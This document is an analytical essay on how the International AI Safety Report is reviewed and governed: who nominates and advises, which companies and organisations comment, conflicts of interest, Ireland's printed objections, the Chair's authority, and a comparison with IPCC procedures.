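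On this reading, the other governments didn't sign anything substantial either, but only let their names stand. That still has some meaning, because the American decision shows that a government can take its name off. The 29 that remained were at least content to be publicly associated with the Report. They include China, whose government might have been expected to be wary of a project run largely from London.

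The practical effect on the review was small. The US commented on drafts, although Bengio did not specify whether the "earlier versions" included the consolidated draft. American companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the edition, and at least eight of the 24 senior advisers worked at US universities or institutes. The main loss was political weight, because the country where most leading AI developers are based is no longer listed as a participant.

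### Whether there were more than 30

The 2026 edition describes the Panel several times as having nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct if "over 30" counts countries and organisations together, since 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN make 32. Many readers will wrongly take it to mean more than 30 countries, plus organisations.

Earlier wording was easier to interpret. The UK government's page for the January 2025 edition referred to "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations", an exact total that clearly included both. After the US left, "30 countries" was no longer true, but the looser phrase made it possible to keep the number 30. TIME's "30 governments and international organizations" matches neither the number of countries nor the full total.

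In the abstract posted with the online version, Bengio and colleagues give a more precise number, writing that "29 nations, the UN, the OECD, and the EU each nominated a representative". That is accurate for the final membership, but the United States had also nominated a representative, whose name was on the UK government's list in July 2025. The edition's list of contributors doesn't show that a thirtieth government commented on the drafts, or whether any of its comments changed the text.

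## Senior advisers, outside specialists, companies and civil society groups

Governments chose fewer than a fifth of the reviewers of the 2026 edition. Bengio appointed the senior advisers and the writers picked the specialists, but nobody seems to have explained publicly who picked the companies and civil society organisations.

### The senior advisers

Senior advisers guide the writers and later read the consolidated draft, so they are partly insiders. Journal referees usually have no stake in the paper they review, whereas senior advisers are to share credit for the Report under the UK government's 2024 rules. Since their names will be on it, they have a good reason to read the draft carefully. But unlike Panel members, they have no right under the rules to print an objection, so an adviser who loses an argument can only accept the result or leave.

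The group of senior advisers grew from 26 people for the interim report to 32 in January 2025, then shrank to 24 in 2026. Sixteen advised on all three editions. The seven who joined for January 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Nine left before the 2026 edition, including the AI researchers Percy Liang and Dawn Song, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. Only Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University joined. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope but still covers labour markets, for example, so the change in scope doesn't obviously explain the departures.

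The 2024 rules call for experts with a breadth of views, and the advisers disagree in their published work. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in December 2024 put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a very capable machine with a fixed objective would be dangerous, because people can't completely specify what they want. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about human preferences.

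Arvind Narayanan is much more sceptical of such scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient. Acemoglu is sceptical of the economic benefits, and estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

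Narayanan would presumably have objected to a draft that treated loss of control as likely, and Hinton and Russell to one that dismissed it. Members of the writing team disagreed about this too. Kapoor helped write both full editions, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has studied how AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, joined for the 2026 edition. The advisers' comments are not public, so their published views are only a guide to what they told the writers.

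The advisers are less varied in where they work. Of the 24 in 2026, at least nine were at US institutions, four were in the UK and two were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. None listed an African institution or an AI company as an employer.

### The informal reviewers

The 2026 edition had 71 "informal reviewers", far more than the handful of outside individuals thanked in each earlier edition. They include the labour economist David Autor, Max Roser of the website Our World in Data, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Three of them (Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South) were writers of the January 2025 edition. Two others, Matthijs Maas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the paper with Pouget and others that criticised the process for the interim report.

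Bengio and colleagues give affiliations for every writer and senior adviser but not for these 71 specialists, some of whom work for AI developers. James Manyika is a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind. A reader checking which companies saw the drafts would probably look at the list of industry reviewers, where Google DeepMind appears once, and miss Manyika and Dafoe.

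### Why Bengio excluded companies and then invited them

Companies had no formal part in the review of the interim report. In a note at the end of that report, Bengio wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded" input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The team had also consulted very few civil society organisations. It thanked four, all based in the UK: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Bengio described these limits as some of the difficult decisions the short schedule had forced on the team.

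In the same note, Bengio invited companies and civil society organisations to contribute to the next edition. Companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and also produced research on assessing and reducing risks, which the interim report already cited. Civil society organisations had done work that was "crucial for the field's understanding" of the risks. Bengio asked both to email evidence to the Secretariat and promised details of a fuller process later. The UK government's press release for the interim report said such feedback would help the Report keep pace with the technology.

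Companies still had money at stake in how the Report described their products, and Bengio didn't argue that this conflict of interest had gone away. The change suggests he had come to think that leaving out their knowledge was worse than the risk of hearing from them, or that more time would allow the writers to deal with that risk.

The exclusion had also been less complete than the note implies, because three of the governments' nominees to the Panel worked for companies and could comment on the interim draft. The writers also relied heavily on companies' publications. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors at one. Thirty of the first 80 references in the interim report have an asterisk. Those 80 mostly support the chapter on capabilities, where companies are the main source of data, so the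 share may well be lower elsewhere.

Even that count understates companies' research. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, has no asterisk, apparently because it appeared at an academic conference. The asterisks are still useful, and the team kept using them in the Key Updates.

The case for hearing from companies is fairly strong. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that much of the most current information about advanced AI is proprietary, and that the original process had no way to use it. They also warned that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could affect what companies share. Letting companies review drafts solves only part of this problem. A reviewer at Anthropic can correct a mistaken description of Anthropic's safeguards, but the writers can't easily cite unpublished test results that the reviewer mentions, because readers couldn't check those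 results and the rules require high-quality sources.

The companies' role also changed between the invitation, in which Bengio asked for evidence, and the next edition. By January 2025, 14 companies had reviewed the text, which let them object to particular sentences about their own industry.

### Which organisations reviewed the full editions

Bengio and colleagues thanked 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies for reviewing the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition had 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies as reviewers, including most of those that reviewed the earlier edition.

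| Group | Both editions | January 2025 only | February 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu.ai | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |
| Civil society | 18 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla Foundation, RAND and the Royal Society | Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group | 12 organisations, including AI Safety Asia, the Equiano Institute, the Institute for Law & AI and NASSCOM |

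OpenAI is the most important addition to the 2026 reviewers. It did not appear among the reviewers of the January 2025 edition, even though Bengio wrote a special note in it about the test results of OpenAI's o3 model. The South Korean developers LG AI Research and Naver and the Italian developer Domyn also joined for 2026.

The most notable departure is Zhipu.ai, the only prominent Chinese developer on the earlier list. No comparable Chinese company replaced it. DeepSeek, whose R1 model Bengio discussed in the January 2025 note, is on neither list, nor are Amazon, Mistral or xAI. The lists name only those that took part, so readers cannot tell whether an absent company declined, missed the deadline or never received an invitation.

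The 30 reviewers counted as civil society include some from organisations with ties to business or the state. NASSCOM is the trade association of India's technology industry, and its members include large companies. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, receives much of its money from the government. Moving these two to other categories wouldn't change the overall picture.

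Governments may also have helped choose some of the organisations. Many of them come from countries that have a seat on the Panel but few well-known AI groups. New Zealand, Rwanda, Switzerland and Türkiye each have at least one on the 2026 list, and Israel has two. This could be because Panel nominees suggested organisations from their own countries, but it could also be because the Secretariat was trying to cover every participating country. The Australian government lists four Australian reviewers of the 2026 edition directly after its Panel representative and calls them "contributors", but doesn't say how they were recruited.

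The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission on the design of the UN's scientific panel, recommended publishing the working groups' reports first as preliminary drafts. This would be more open than review by invitation, because organisations could comment without waiting to be asked. The drawback is that companies and governments could also campaign publicly against passages they disliked before the text was final.

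### Organisations that both wrote and reviewed

Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition also employed people who wrote it or advised on it.

| Organisation | Editions for which it is thanked | Role of its staff in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Interim, 2025, 2026 | Vasilios Mavroudis, writer |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 2025, 2026 | Scott Singer, writer; Jane Munga, senior adviser |
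| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Interim, 2025, 2026 | Richard Moulange, writer |
| GovAI | Interim, 2025, 2026 | Sam Manning, writer |
| SaferAI | 2025, 2026 | Malcolm Murray, chapter lead |

GovAI, a research organisation in the UK, has the most connections to the report. Its staff page shows that Manning, a writer of the 2026 edition, worked there, as did three of that edition's informal reviewers: Markus Anderljung, Alan Chan and Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director. GovAI also reviewed the edition as an institution. The January 2025 edition lists Garfinkel, one of its writers, under the University of Oxford, although he was already running GovAI.

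In its annual report for 2024, GovAI says that its researchers' work informed both the first international report on AI risks and leading AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe and assess those frameworks in the second Key Update and the 2026 edition. People who helped design a framework know its details well, but they may be slower to see why it might fail.

SaferAI has a different kind of interest because it publishes ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. A finding in the Report that the companies' practices are weak would support SaferAI's own work. SaferAI's institutional comments also went to a team in which one of its own staff, Murray, was a chapter lead.

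Carnegie had co-published Pouget and colleagues' criticism of the original process, which Singer co-wrote. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, was working in the Secretariat by January 2025. The project was evidently willing to recruit its critics. Carnegie's website now lists the 2026 edition among its research, under the names of Singer and Munga (2026), and describes it as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Universities gain prestige in the same way. Ali (2025), for example, presented Narayanan on Princeton's website as a contributor to the January 2025 edition, which the article called a UK government report.

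None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly. Relatively few people have studied AI companies' safety frameworks or the biological risks of AI in depth, and many of them work at the same few institutions. An organisation's review may also come from staff who disagree with their colleague on the writing team. The overlap still weakens the review as an outside check, because a colleague is less likely than a stranger to question an assumption they both share.

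### Advisers who changed jobs

The interim report notes that two senior advisers, Paul Christiano and Pascale Fung, advised on it before Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute and Fung joined Meta. The January 2025 edition has a similar note for Olubayo Adekanmbi, a senior adviser who joined the company EqualyzAI.

The notes show that the team saw a possible conflict of interest, but they don't give dates, so readers can't tell whether Fung stopped advising months before accepting the job at Meta or only days before starting it. Of the two advisers who left in 2024, the team dropped Christiano from the list after the interim report but kept Fung on it in January 2025, with the same note. Fung's advice presumably dated from the interim report, on which the later edition was based. By then Meta was itself reviewing drafts.

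### What contributors disclosed

Under the 2024 rules, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". In practice, the editions have mostly disclosed affiliations. They list an employer or institution for almost every writer and adviser, note changes of job, and mark companies' publications with asterisks. None of the three longer publications has a declaration of interests in its table of contents, and no separate register of contributors' funding, shareholdings or consulting work appears to be public. The Secretariat may have collected such information privately.

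Affiliations reveal some interests. Since October 2025, Bengio, the report's Chair, has been listed under LawZero as well as Mila and the Université de Montréal. Anyone who looks up LawZero can learn that Bengio founded and leads this non-profit, which works on one approach to making AI systems safer.

Funding is harder to trace. Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who helped write the January 2025 edition, worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Bengio's note on o3 in that edition included the model's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch had developed with funding from OpenAI, the maker of o3. Epoch had publicly acknowledged the funding by the time the edition came out, but the caption beneath the scores cites Epoch without mentioning it. The funding may not have affected the score, but readers would have learned of it from a short declaration of interests.

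The organisers answer the charge of industry influence by saying that reviewers only gave advice. On its page for the January 2025 edition, the UK government denied that industry had any influence over the content, but also wrote that the Chair and writers had considered all feedback and "included it where needed". In his foreword to the same edition, Bengio thanks companies and civil society organisations for feedback that made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been". If companies' comments did this, they influenced the content in the ordinary sense of the word. The denial is defensible only if "influence" means the power to insist on a change.

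Bengio and colleagues make a narrower claim in the 2026 edition, that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". This is a reasonable answer to concerns about the companies, since no writer listed an AI developer as an employer, but a weaker one to concerns about the five civil society organisations, whose employees were among the writers.

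## How reviewers' comments were weighed and disagreement recorded

The 2024 rules put one formal limit on the writing team's discretion. If the writers reject a Panel member's objection to the text, the member can have it printed in the Report. Companies, civil society organisations and senior advisers do not have this right. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used the right twice in the interim report. Readers can compare his printed objections with the next edition to see how the writers dealt with them.

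### From a Panel member's comment to a printed objection

The UK government's rules for the Panel's comments come down to five steps:

1. The Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates edits to the draft.
2. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the Panel's members to a consensus on the content.
3. If the members still disagree after their meetings, the Chair decides.
4. The Panel receives a near-final version.
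5. Members who still differ can have their views noted in the Report, in a footnote or an appendix.

Suppose one nominee thinks a section exaggerates the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and another thinks it is about right. The Secretariat would put both comments together and might suggest wording that satisfies both. If that failed, Bengio would choose the wording after the Panel met. The first nominee would then see it in the near-final version and could accept it or ask for a note of disagreement, but could not block the wording or delay publication.

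The procedure covers disagreements between Panel members, but not a case in which the nominees all agree with one another and the writers disagree with them. Bengio has final authority over content and wording, so he could presumably keep a sentence that every nominee opposed, though the report would then print a long list of objections.

The rules don't provide for a vote or a formula for weighing comments. An objection from China's nominee has the same formal status as one from Rwanda's, as does a lawyer's comment on a technical point compared with a computer scientist's. The closest thing to a standard is the requirement in the general principles that contributors assess evidence impartially and explain where and why experts disagree.

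Under those principles, the report can also record disagreement in the main text, without names. The January 2025 edition, for example, states that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. A nominee who held any of these views could find it there and would have little need for a footnote. Footnotes are more useful for objections that a summary of the evidence can't resolve, such as an objection to the choice of topics.

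The rules don't set a maximum length for an objection, provide for a reply, or specify who writes the note. Bengio has authority over the wording of the final version, with no stated exception for differing views. In theory he could edit one, although rewriting it against the member's wishes would defeat its purpose.

### Comments from other reviewers

The published procedure for handling comments from reviewers outside the Panel is a single sentence. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that the writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider reviewers' feedback and "incorporate it where appropriate". They don't define "appropriate" or explain who decides if a section writer and a chapter lead disagree about a company's comment.

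The sentence also covers the Panel, so on this account a comment from India's nominee goes through the same process as one from Meta. If the nominee has any additional rights, they come from the 2024 rules, which may not apply to that edition.

Allowing only the governments' nominees to have objections printed can be defended. Readers may take a country's name at the front of the Report as a sign that its government accepts the contents, and a printed objection corrects that impression. Few readers would draw the same conclusion from a company's name in the acknowledgements. Leaving out the senior advisers is harder to defend, because they share credit for the text. Any of these reviewers can publish a criticism elsewhere, but people who read only the Report would not see it.

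In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that feedback from scientists, companies, civil society organisations and policymakers after the interim report had "strongly informed" the new text. The foreword lists several changes, including a new discussion of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and a structure better suited to policymakers, but doesn't attribute any of them to a particular reviewer or group.

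### Ireland's objections to the interim report

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" near the back, after Bengio's closing note. Bengio and colleagues explain there that the Panel saw a near-final version and that members could have any remaining differences noted, so the team followed the last two steps of the procedure for that report. The page has two entries, both under Seoighe's name and country, and none from the other 31 nominees.

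In his first entry, Seoighe called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report describes the future of AI as undecided, but he worried that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

In the second entry, Seoighe asked for later editions to assess how generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) affects society, in areas such as education, democratic processes and the information people receive. He wanted the assessment to include the range of regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone develops or deploys it, and considered their absence "a significant omission".

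Neither entry is about a disputed scientific finding, which may be why both were still unresolved when the near-final version went out. Writers can handle a disputed fact by citing the evidence on each side, but they can't easily do that with a complaint about the tone of the whole document. The report's writers also had little time to add new topics before the Seoul summit.

The entries are in reported form ("Noted concern that..."), which suggests that the Secretariat summarized what Seoighe had sent, perhaps with his approval. No reply follows them. Bengio wrote in his closing note that a balanced discussion was especially important to him, but he didn't mention the Irish criticism. His examples of topics that needed more attention in the next edition included the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and its effects on the environment, but not human rights.

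### What the January 2025 edition did about them

Seoighe's two entries contain five separate points, and the next edition dealt with them unevenly.

| Irish point | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone too negative | Future "uncertain" but not inevitable; precautionary principle in the conclusion | More on benefits; warning against fatalism; principle gone from the conclusion |
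| Information and democracy | Section on disinformation and public opinion | Revised section, with a more optimistic scenario |
| Education | No section of its own | No section of its own |
| Regulatory approaches | Non-technical measures out of scope | Some governance practices described; no comment on which policies are appropriate |
| Human rights assessments | Not among the risk management tools listed | Included in the text and in a table of practices |

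The tone moved in the direction Seoighe wanted. Near the front of the January 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective. They described its current and potential benefits as "vast", though outside the Report's scope. In a new key finding, which begins "AI does not happen to us", they warned that uncertainty about the technology "can evoke fatalism". The interim report had already stated that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable, but the warning about fatalism closely fits Seoighe's complaint.

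The interim report's conclusion also cited the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is complete, to justify an urgent effort to reach consensus. The January 2025 conclusion still calls for urgency but omits the principle. The principle may have been dropped because it is a position on policy, on which the Report is supposed to be neutral, rather than because of the Irish objection.

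Other passages are about as grim as before. Both conclusions list large-scale unemployment, AI-aided terrorism and humanity losing control of AI systems among the worst outcomes. The sentence "The stakes are high" appears once in the interim report's opening description of the project and twice in the equivalent passage of the January edition. Someone who found the first report too negative might easily have thought the same of the second.

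Seoighe may have become less concerned about the tone. In his interview with Silicon Republic after publication, he said the purpose of the exercise was to ask "what can go wrong?" The article doesn't mention his complaint about the tone.

His request for more on society had less effect. The interim report already discussed the risk that people would stop trusting information in general, and that liars would benefit by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. The January edition repeats this and adds that society might adapt, as it did to image-editing software. It also cites a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure its direct effects. That was too little evidence for a very firm assessment of how AI was affecting democracy.

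Neither edition has a section on education. The January executive summary mentions cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year, as an example of how quickly a risk can appear.

Ireland also got little of what it wanted on regulation. The interim report excluded political, legal and social measures while calling them "equally important". The January edition still has a chapter on "technical approaches" to managing risk, although its table of practices includes whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues again declined to say which policies would be appropriate. The rules forbid recommendations, but the team could still have described neutrally how different countries regulate AI.

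Human rights assessments are the clearest success. The interim report's section on risk management lists forecasting, field testing, audits and other tools, but no rights assessments. In the corresponding section of the January edition, Bengio and colleagues describe human rights impact assessments as "highly relevant for AI systems of all kinds". The table there gives the EU AI Act's Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments as an example of how to assess risk.

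Seoighe was apparently satisfied, although one sentence and one table entry are a modest response to a "significant omission". He credited the British team with addressing the objection and told Silicon Republic that Ireland had "just wanted to make sure" the Report referred to the impact on individuals and their rights. This is less than he had asked for in the printed entry, which was about how assessments help reduce risks before anyone builds a system.

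The table entry also wrongly describes the assessments as a duty of developers of high-risk AI systems. Article 27 of the Act gives the duty to certain organisations that deploy such systems, such as public bodies. The review might have been expected to catch this mistake, because the EU's nominee on the Panel worked at the European AI Office, which helps to implement the Act. The writers may have added the entry too late for the Panel to check it properly.

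Seoighe was closely involved, so his statement is good evidence that the team acted on Irish comments, but it is weaker evidence that printing the objection led to the change. He referred to objections in "earlier drafts", which could mean the interim report or unpublished drafts of the January edition. Susan Leavy, by then a senior adviser, could also have raised the matter herself. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also gave the writers a reason to mention rights assessments, whether or not Ireland objected.

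The gain was partly lost in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues list human rights among the broader effects of AI that other assessments consider, including the one by the UN's scientific panel. Rights assessments could still come up as a way to manage risk, but AI's effects on rights are no longer part of the Report's focus.

### Why the full reports list no differing views

Neither full report lists a "Differing views" section in its table of contents, which suggests that neither has a separate section like the earlier Irish page. Disagreement could still be recorded in footnotes, which the rules also allow and a table of contents would not show.

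General agreement probably does not explain the lack of printed objections, at least in the January 2025 edition. Its contributors, including the Panel, said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But they could have accepted the text as a fair account of their disagreement, in which case nobody would have needed a printed objection.

The writers may also have dealt with objections before the final version. Seoighe's account supports this directly, but only for one subject and one country. The writers had more time than for the interim report, and they knew from the Irish entries what at least one nominee would object to.

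Some nominees may have had objections that they preferred not to publish. The interim report printed a differing view with the member's name and country, so an official might have needed a minister's approval before submitting one. Raising the matter privately would have been easier. Even in May 2024, when nominees could definitely publish a differing view, only one of 32 did. But objecting doesn't seem to have harmed Ireland's position, since Seoighe was still on the Panel for the next edition.

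The last possibility is that the option to print differing views had lapsed. This can't explain January 2025 unless the team failed to follow the rules, which explicitly covered that edition. By 2026, the Secretariat may have stopped offering to print differing views, since that edition's account of the review doesn't mention them. The United States declined to sign the 2026 edition, so the lack of a section on differing views can't mean that every government that commented was content.

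The evidence for January 2025 therefore favours some mixture of accommodation and acceptance, with an unknown amount of reluctance. The evidence for 2026 doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A short statement that members had been offered the option and none had used it would have shown that the rule hadn't lapsed, but it wouldn't have ruled out reluctance.

### What outsiders can learn about the comments

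The team printed Seoighe's objections, so outsiders can trace them from the reviewer to the published text, which they can't do for ordinary comments. The three longer editions list many of the people and organisations that commented, but their contents pages show no collection of comments or replies, and their opening pages don't give the share of comments the team accepted.

This leaves outsiders to compare one published edition with the next, as with the Irish objections. But a change between editions can have several causes, as the addition of rights assessments shows. Some comments also leave no trace, such as one that the writers rejected or one that led them to delete a paragraph from an unpublished draft.

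First-hand accounts fill only a little of this gap. Seoighe described one successful objection and called it "only one small part" of the Irish input, but did not describe the rest. This account and Stephen Casper's recollections of industry feedback show that people on the writing side read comments and sometimes acted on them. Two accounts are too few to show whether governments had more success than companies, or large countries more than small ones.

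Other assessments have published more about the feedback they received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, is a useful comparison because it covers similar technology and also had to keep up with a fast-moving field. The group posted a draft online in March 2025 with a comment form and received over 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. A section of the final version summarizes the feedback without naming individuals and explains how the group used it. The IPCC publishes the comments themselves, along with the report writers' replies.

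The Report's team has reasons to be more careful. The rules allow for government confidentiality, and nominees and companies may speak more frankly if their comments stay private. A summary in the Californian style would avoid most of these problems, but the Panel has only about thirty members, so readers could probably guess who had made a comment about, say, the Kenyan labour market. Even so, the team could publish how many comments each group made and how many led to changes, without exposing anyone.

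Anyone can also use the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to request the comments held by the AI Security Institute, which is part of the UK government. The Act's exemptions for information that another state has supplied in confidence, and for disclosures likely to harm the UK's relations with other countries, fit much of this material well. The government would find it harder to use those grounds to withhold a simple total. Mila is a Canadian non-profit and not a public authority under the Act, so the Act would not cover documents that Mila holds only for its own purposes.

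## The chair's final say, and how other scientific panels share it with governments

As Chair, Bengio can overrule any reviewer of the Report. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Chair takes advice from the Panel and then has the final decision on the Report's scope, the composition of the writing team, and the content, "including wording in the final version".

Together these powers cover almost the whole process. The scope determines what kinds of experts the Report needs, the experts Bengio appoints write the text, and he settles any disputes left at the end. By the time the Panel comments on a full draft, he has already set the scope and appointed the experts. The Secretariat advises him on appointments and on making the text suitable for policymakers, but he doesn't have to take its advice either.

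The rules' general principles, such as neutrality on policy, limit how the Chair may use these powers. But no one can appeal the Chair's decisions, and there is no procedure for removing a Chair who ignores the principles. The remaining checks work mainly through embarrassment. A nominee can ask for an objection to be printed, a senior adviser can resign, and a government can withdraw its name, as the United States apparently did in 2026.

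Accounts differ on whether governments chose this arrangement. Pouget and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the UK had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the Chair full editorial control, whereas the UK government (2025) presented the procedures as agreed with the Panel. Both accounts could be true if the UK wrote the rules and the nominees then accepted them, including the Chair's power to overrule the nominees.

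### Who has "full discretion"

Under the rules, the Chair alone decides what the Report says, but a reader of the published editions could easily conclude that the thirty or so writers decide together. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the experts writing the Report, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". The 2026 edition has "jointly" instead of "collectively".

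The writing team's full discretion can be reconciled with the Chair's final say. The 2026 edition states the team's discretion under the heading "Independence", next to a reminder that the Report makes no policy recommendations. It means that no government or company could insist on a change. The rules on the Chair's authority also cover disagreements inside the team. Bengio leads the team and shares in its discretion, so his final say within the team is compatible with its independence from outsiders.

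If the writer of the section on labour markets wanted to leave out a forecast as too speculative, Bengio could keep it in. The writer would have no right to a printed objection and could only accept the decision or leave. "Jointly" is therefore a fair description of how the team works only when its members agree.

According to a disclaimer in the January 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of any individual in the writing group, or of the Chair. So it may contain sentences that Bengio would not have written, although he had the power to change them. This makes sense if he uses the final say to settle disputes about the evidence rather than to impose his own opinions. No public account describes him overruling the writers or the Panel on a particular sentence, so it is hard to know how often he uses his final say. The clearest examples of his authority are a change of scope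 and a note that he added under his own title.

### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics that the 2026 edition dropped. Judging by the tables of contents, it also seems to have dropped the gap between countries in AI research and development and the concentration of the market in a few companies, which each had a section in 2025 but not in 2026. The six topics took up nearly 40 of the roughly 95 pages on risks in the 2025 edition. Some of the material may survive in other sections, since the Indian minister's foreword lists "concentration of power" among the new edition's subjects.

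The decision to narrow the scope was formally Bengio's, whoever proposed it during the consultation. The Bletchley Declaration would have supported either scope equally well. It drew attention to particular risks at the frontier of AI, which is one justification for the narrower scope, but it also recognized effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, as the 2026 edition acknowledges.

The other justification was that a narrower Report would complement the UN's scientific panel on AI, which did not yet exist when planning for the edition ended in July 2025. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August, and its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, nine days after the Report came out. Bengio could expect the panel to exist because countries had agreed in September 2024 to create one, but nobody could know what its members would choose to write about.

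The first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published that July, does discuss privacy, environmental harm, the exclusion of many languages and cultures, and the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. Its discussion is briefer than a dedicated section of the Report could be, because the panel's report covers both the benefits and the risks of AI in fewer than 60 pages.

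Bengio chose depth and speed by keeping the report focused on advanced AI, but this choice had a political drawback. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a narrow focus could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including many poorer ones. They also said that a wide scope would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. Representatives of governments with the opposite priorities could advise against Bengio's choice but could not vote against it.

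### The note on o3

Bengio's authority over the content let him add a note on OpenAI's o3 model to the January 2025 edition after the writing period had ended. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after that period closed. Under the heading "Chair's note", Bengio called the model's result on a test of abstract reasoning a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently.

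Bengio wrote that the results suggested developers could overcome earlier limits by giving a model more computing power for each problem, and that the results could have "profound implications" for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. He cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended real-world tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

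No public evidence shows that the Panel saw the note before publication, and the dates make a proper review unlikely. The note mentions DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January 2025, so the finished text existed for nine days at most before the edition appeared. The Secretariat could have emailed it to the 33 nominees in that time, but an official who needed to consult a ministry would have struggled to reply. An earlier version without the sentence on R1 might have gone out sooner.

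Adding the note without showing it to the Panel would not clearly have broken the rules, which entitle the Panel to a "near-final" version without defining the term. The note's heading and use of the first person also make clear to readers that the judgements are Bengio's and not those of the 96 contributors. However, the note seems inconsistent with the disclaimer that the edition does not represent the Chair's views.

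### How the IPCC divides authority

The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, could not have added such a note to one of its reports so easily, because its member governments have to accept the text before publication. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) divide the work between scientists and governments in six main steps:

1. Experts hold a meeting to draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
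2. Governments and observer organisations put forward possible authors. An elected bureau selects the authors from these lists and can add other experts.
3. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for no less than six.
4. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single, integrated set of comments.
5. The authors revise the text in consultation with review editors.
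6. Governments comment in writing on the revised summary for policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line. They also accept the full report, but without going through it in detail.

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, called "approval", "adoption" and "acceptance". Governments approve the short summary, which means that delegates have discussed and agreed every line. They accept the long chapters, which means only that they consider the material comprehensive, objective and balanced. The chapters remain the responsibility of their authors. Adoption is the level in between, in which governments endorse a longer text section by section.

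The IPCC normally appoints two to four review editors for each chapter, and they can't be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, they ensure that all substantive comments receive appropriate consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The Report has no equivalent, and the people who wrote a paragraph help to judge the objections to it. A review editor with no stake in the paragraph could tell them if they had dismissed a serious point.

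The IPCC publishes its drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies only after a report is finished. Reviewers can work in private at first, but they know that anyone can later look up what they asked for and how the authors replied. Publishing the replies also protects the authors, who can show that they refused a government's request and explain why.

Line-by-line approval is slow even for a short text. For a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several other reports, the procedures allow five to seven working days for governments to approve a summary of 5 to 10 pages and adopt a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. Governments can argue about which findings to include and how to phrase them, but the summary is supposed to stay consistent with the science in the full report, so authors take part in the approval.

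Under the same procedures, authors may also change chapters after acceptance where this is necessary to make them consistent with the summary. The changes must be identified in writing, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2018), and are meant to be narrow. Still, delegates' compromise on one sentence of the summary can affect a chapter they never discussed line by line.

Governments have reason to care about these sentences, because ministers and diplomats quote them in speeches and negotiations. The arguments begin with the outline, where some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuels", partly because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

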